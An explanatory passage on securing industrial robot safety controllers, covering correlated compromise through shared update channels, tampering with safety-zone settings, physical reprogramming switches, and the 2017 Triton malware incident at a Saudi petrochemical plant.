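A safety controller that gets its software through the same channel as the rest of the robot may fail in the same attack that compromises the main software. Suppose the main software has a 1% chance per year of being replaced by a hostile version, and the safety controller's software has a 0.1% chance. If the two are independent, both would be replaced in the same year about once in 100,000 years. If one channel serves both, and half of the attackers who replace the main software can also replace the safety controller's, the chance of losing both rises to 0.5% per year, or about once in 200 years. That is 500 times as high as when they are independent.

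Changing the safety limits is a less noticeable way to attack the robot. The size of the zone around the arm and the speed allowed inside it are usually settings, because every factory is different. An attacker who can change the zone from 2 metres to 20 centimetres doesn't need to alter the safety controller's program.

A manufacturer can prevent this with separate keys, a separate cable, and a physical switch that somebody must turn before the controller accepts changes. The switch helps only if people keep it in the right position. In 2017, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The attack was discovered because some controllers detected an error and shut down part of the plant.

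Updating by cable is much less of a burden for a safety controller than for a whole robot. The controller's program is small and changes rarely, and technicians can install a new version during an inspection that the robot needs anyway. During the same inspection, they can check the settings against a paper record and step into the scanner's view to see whether the arm slows down.
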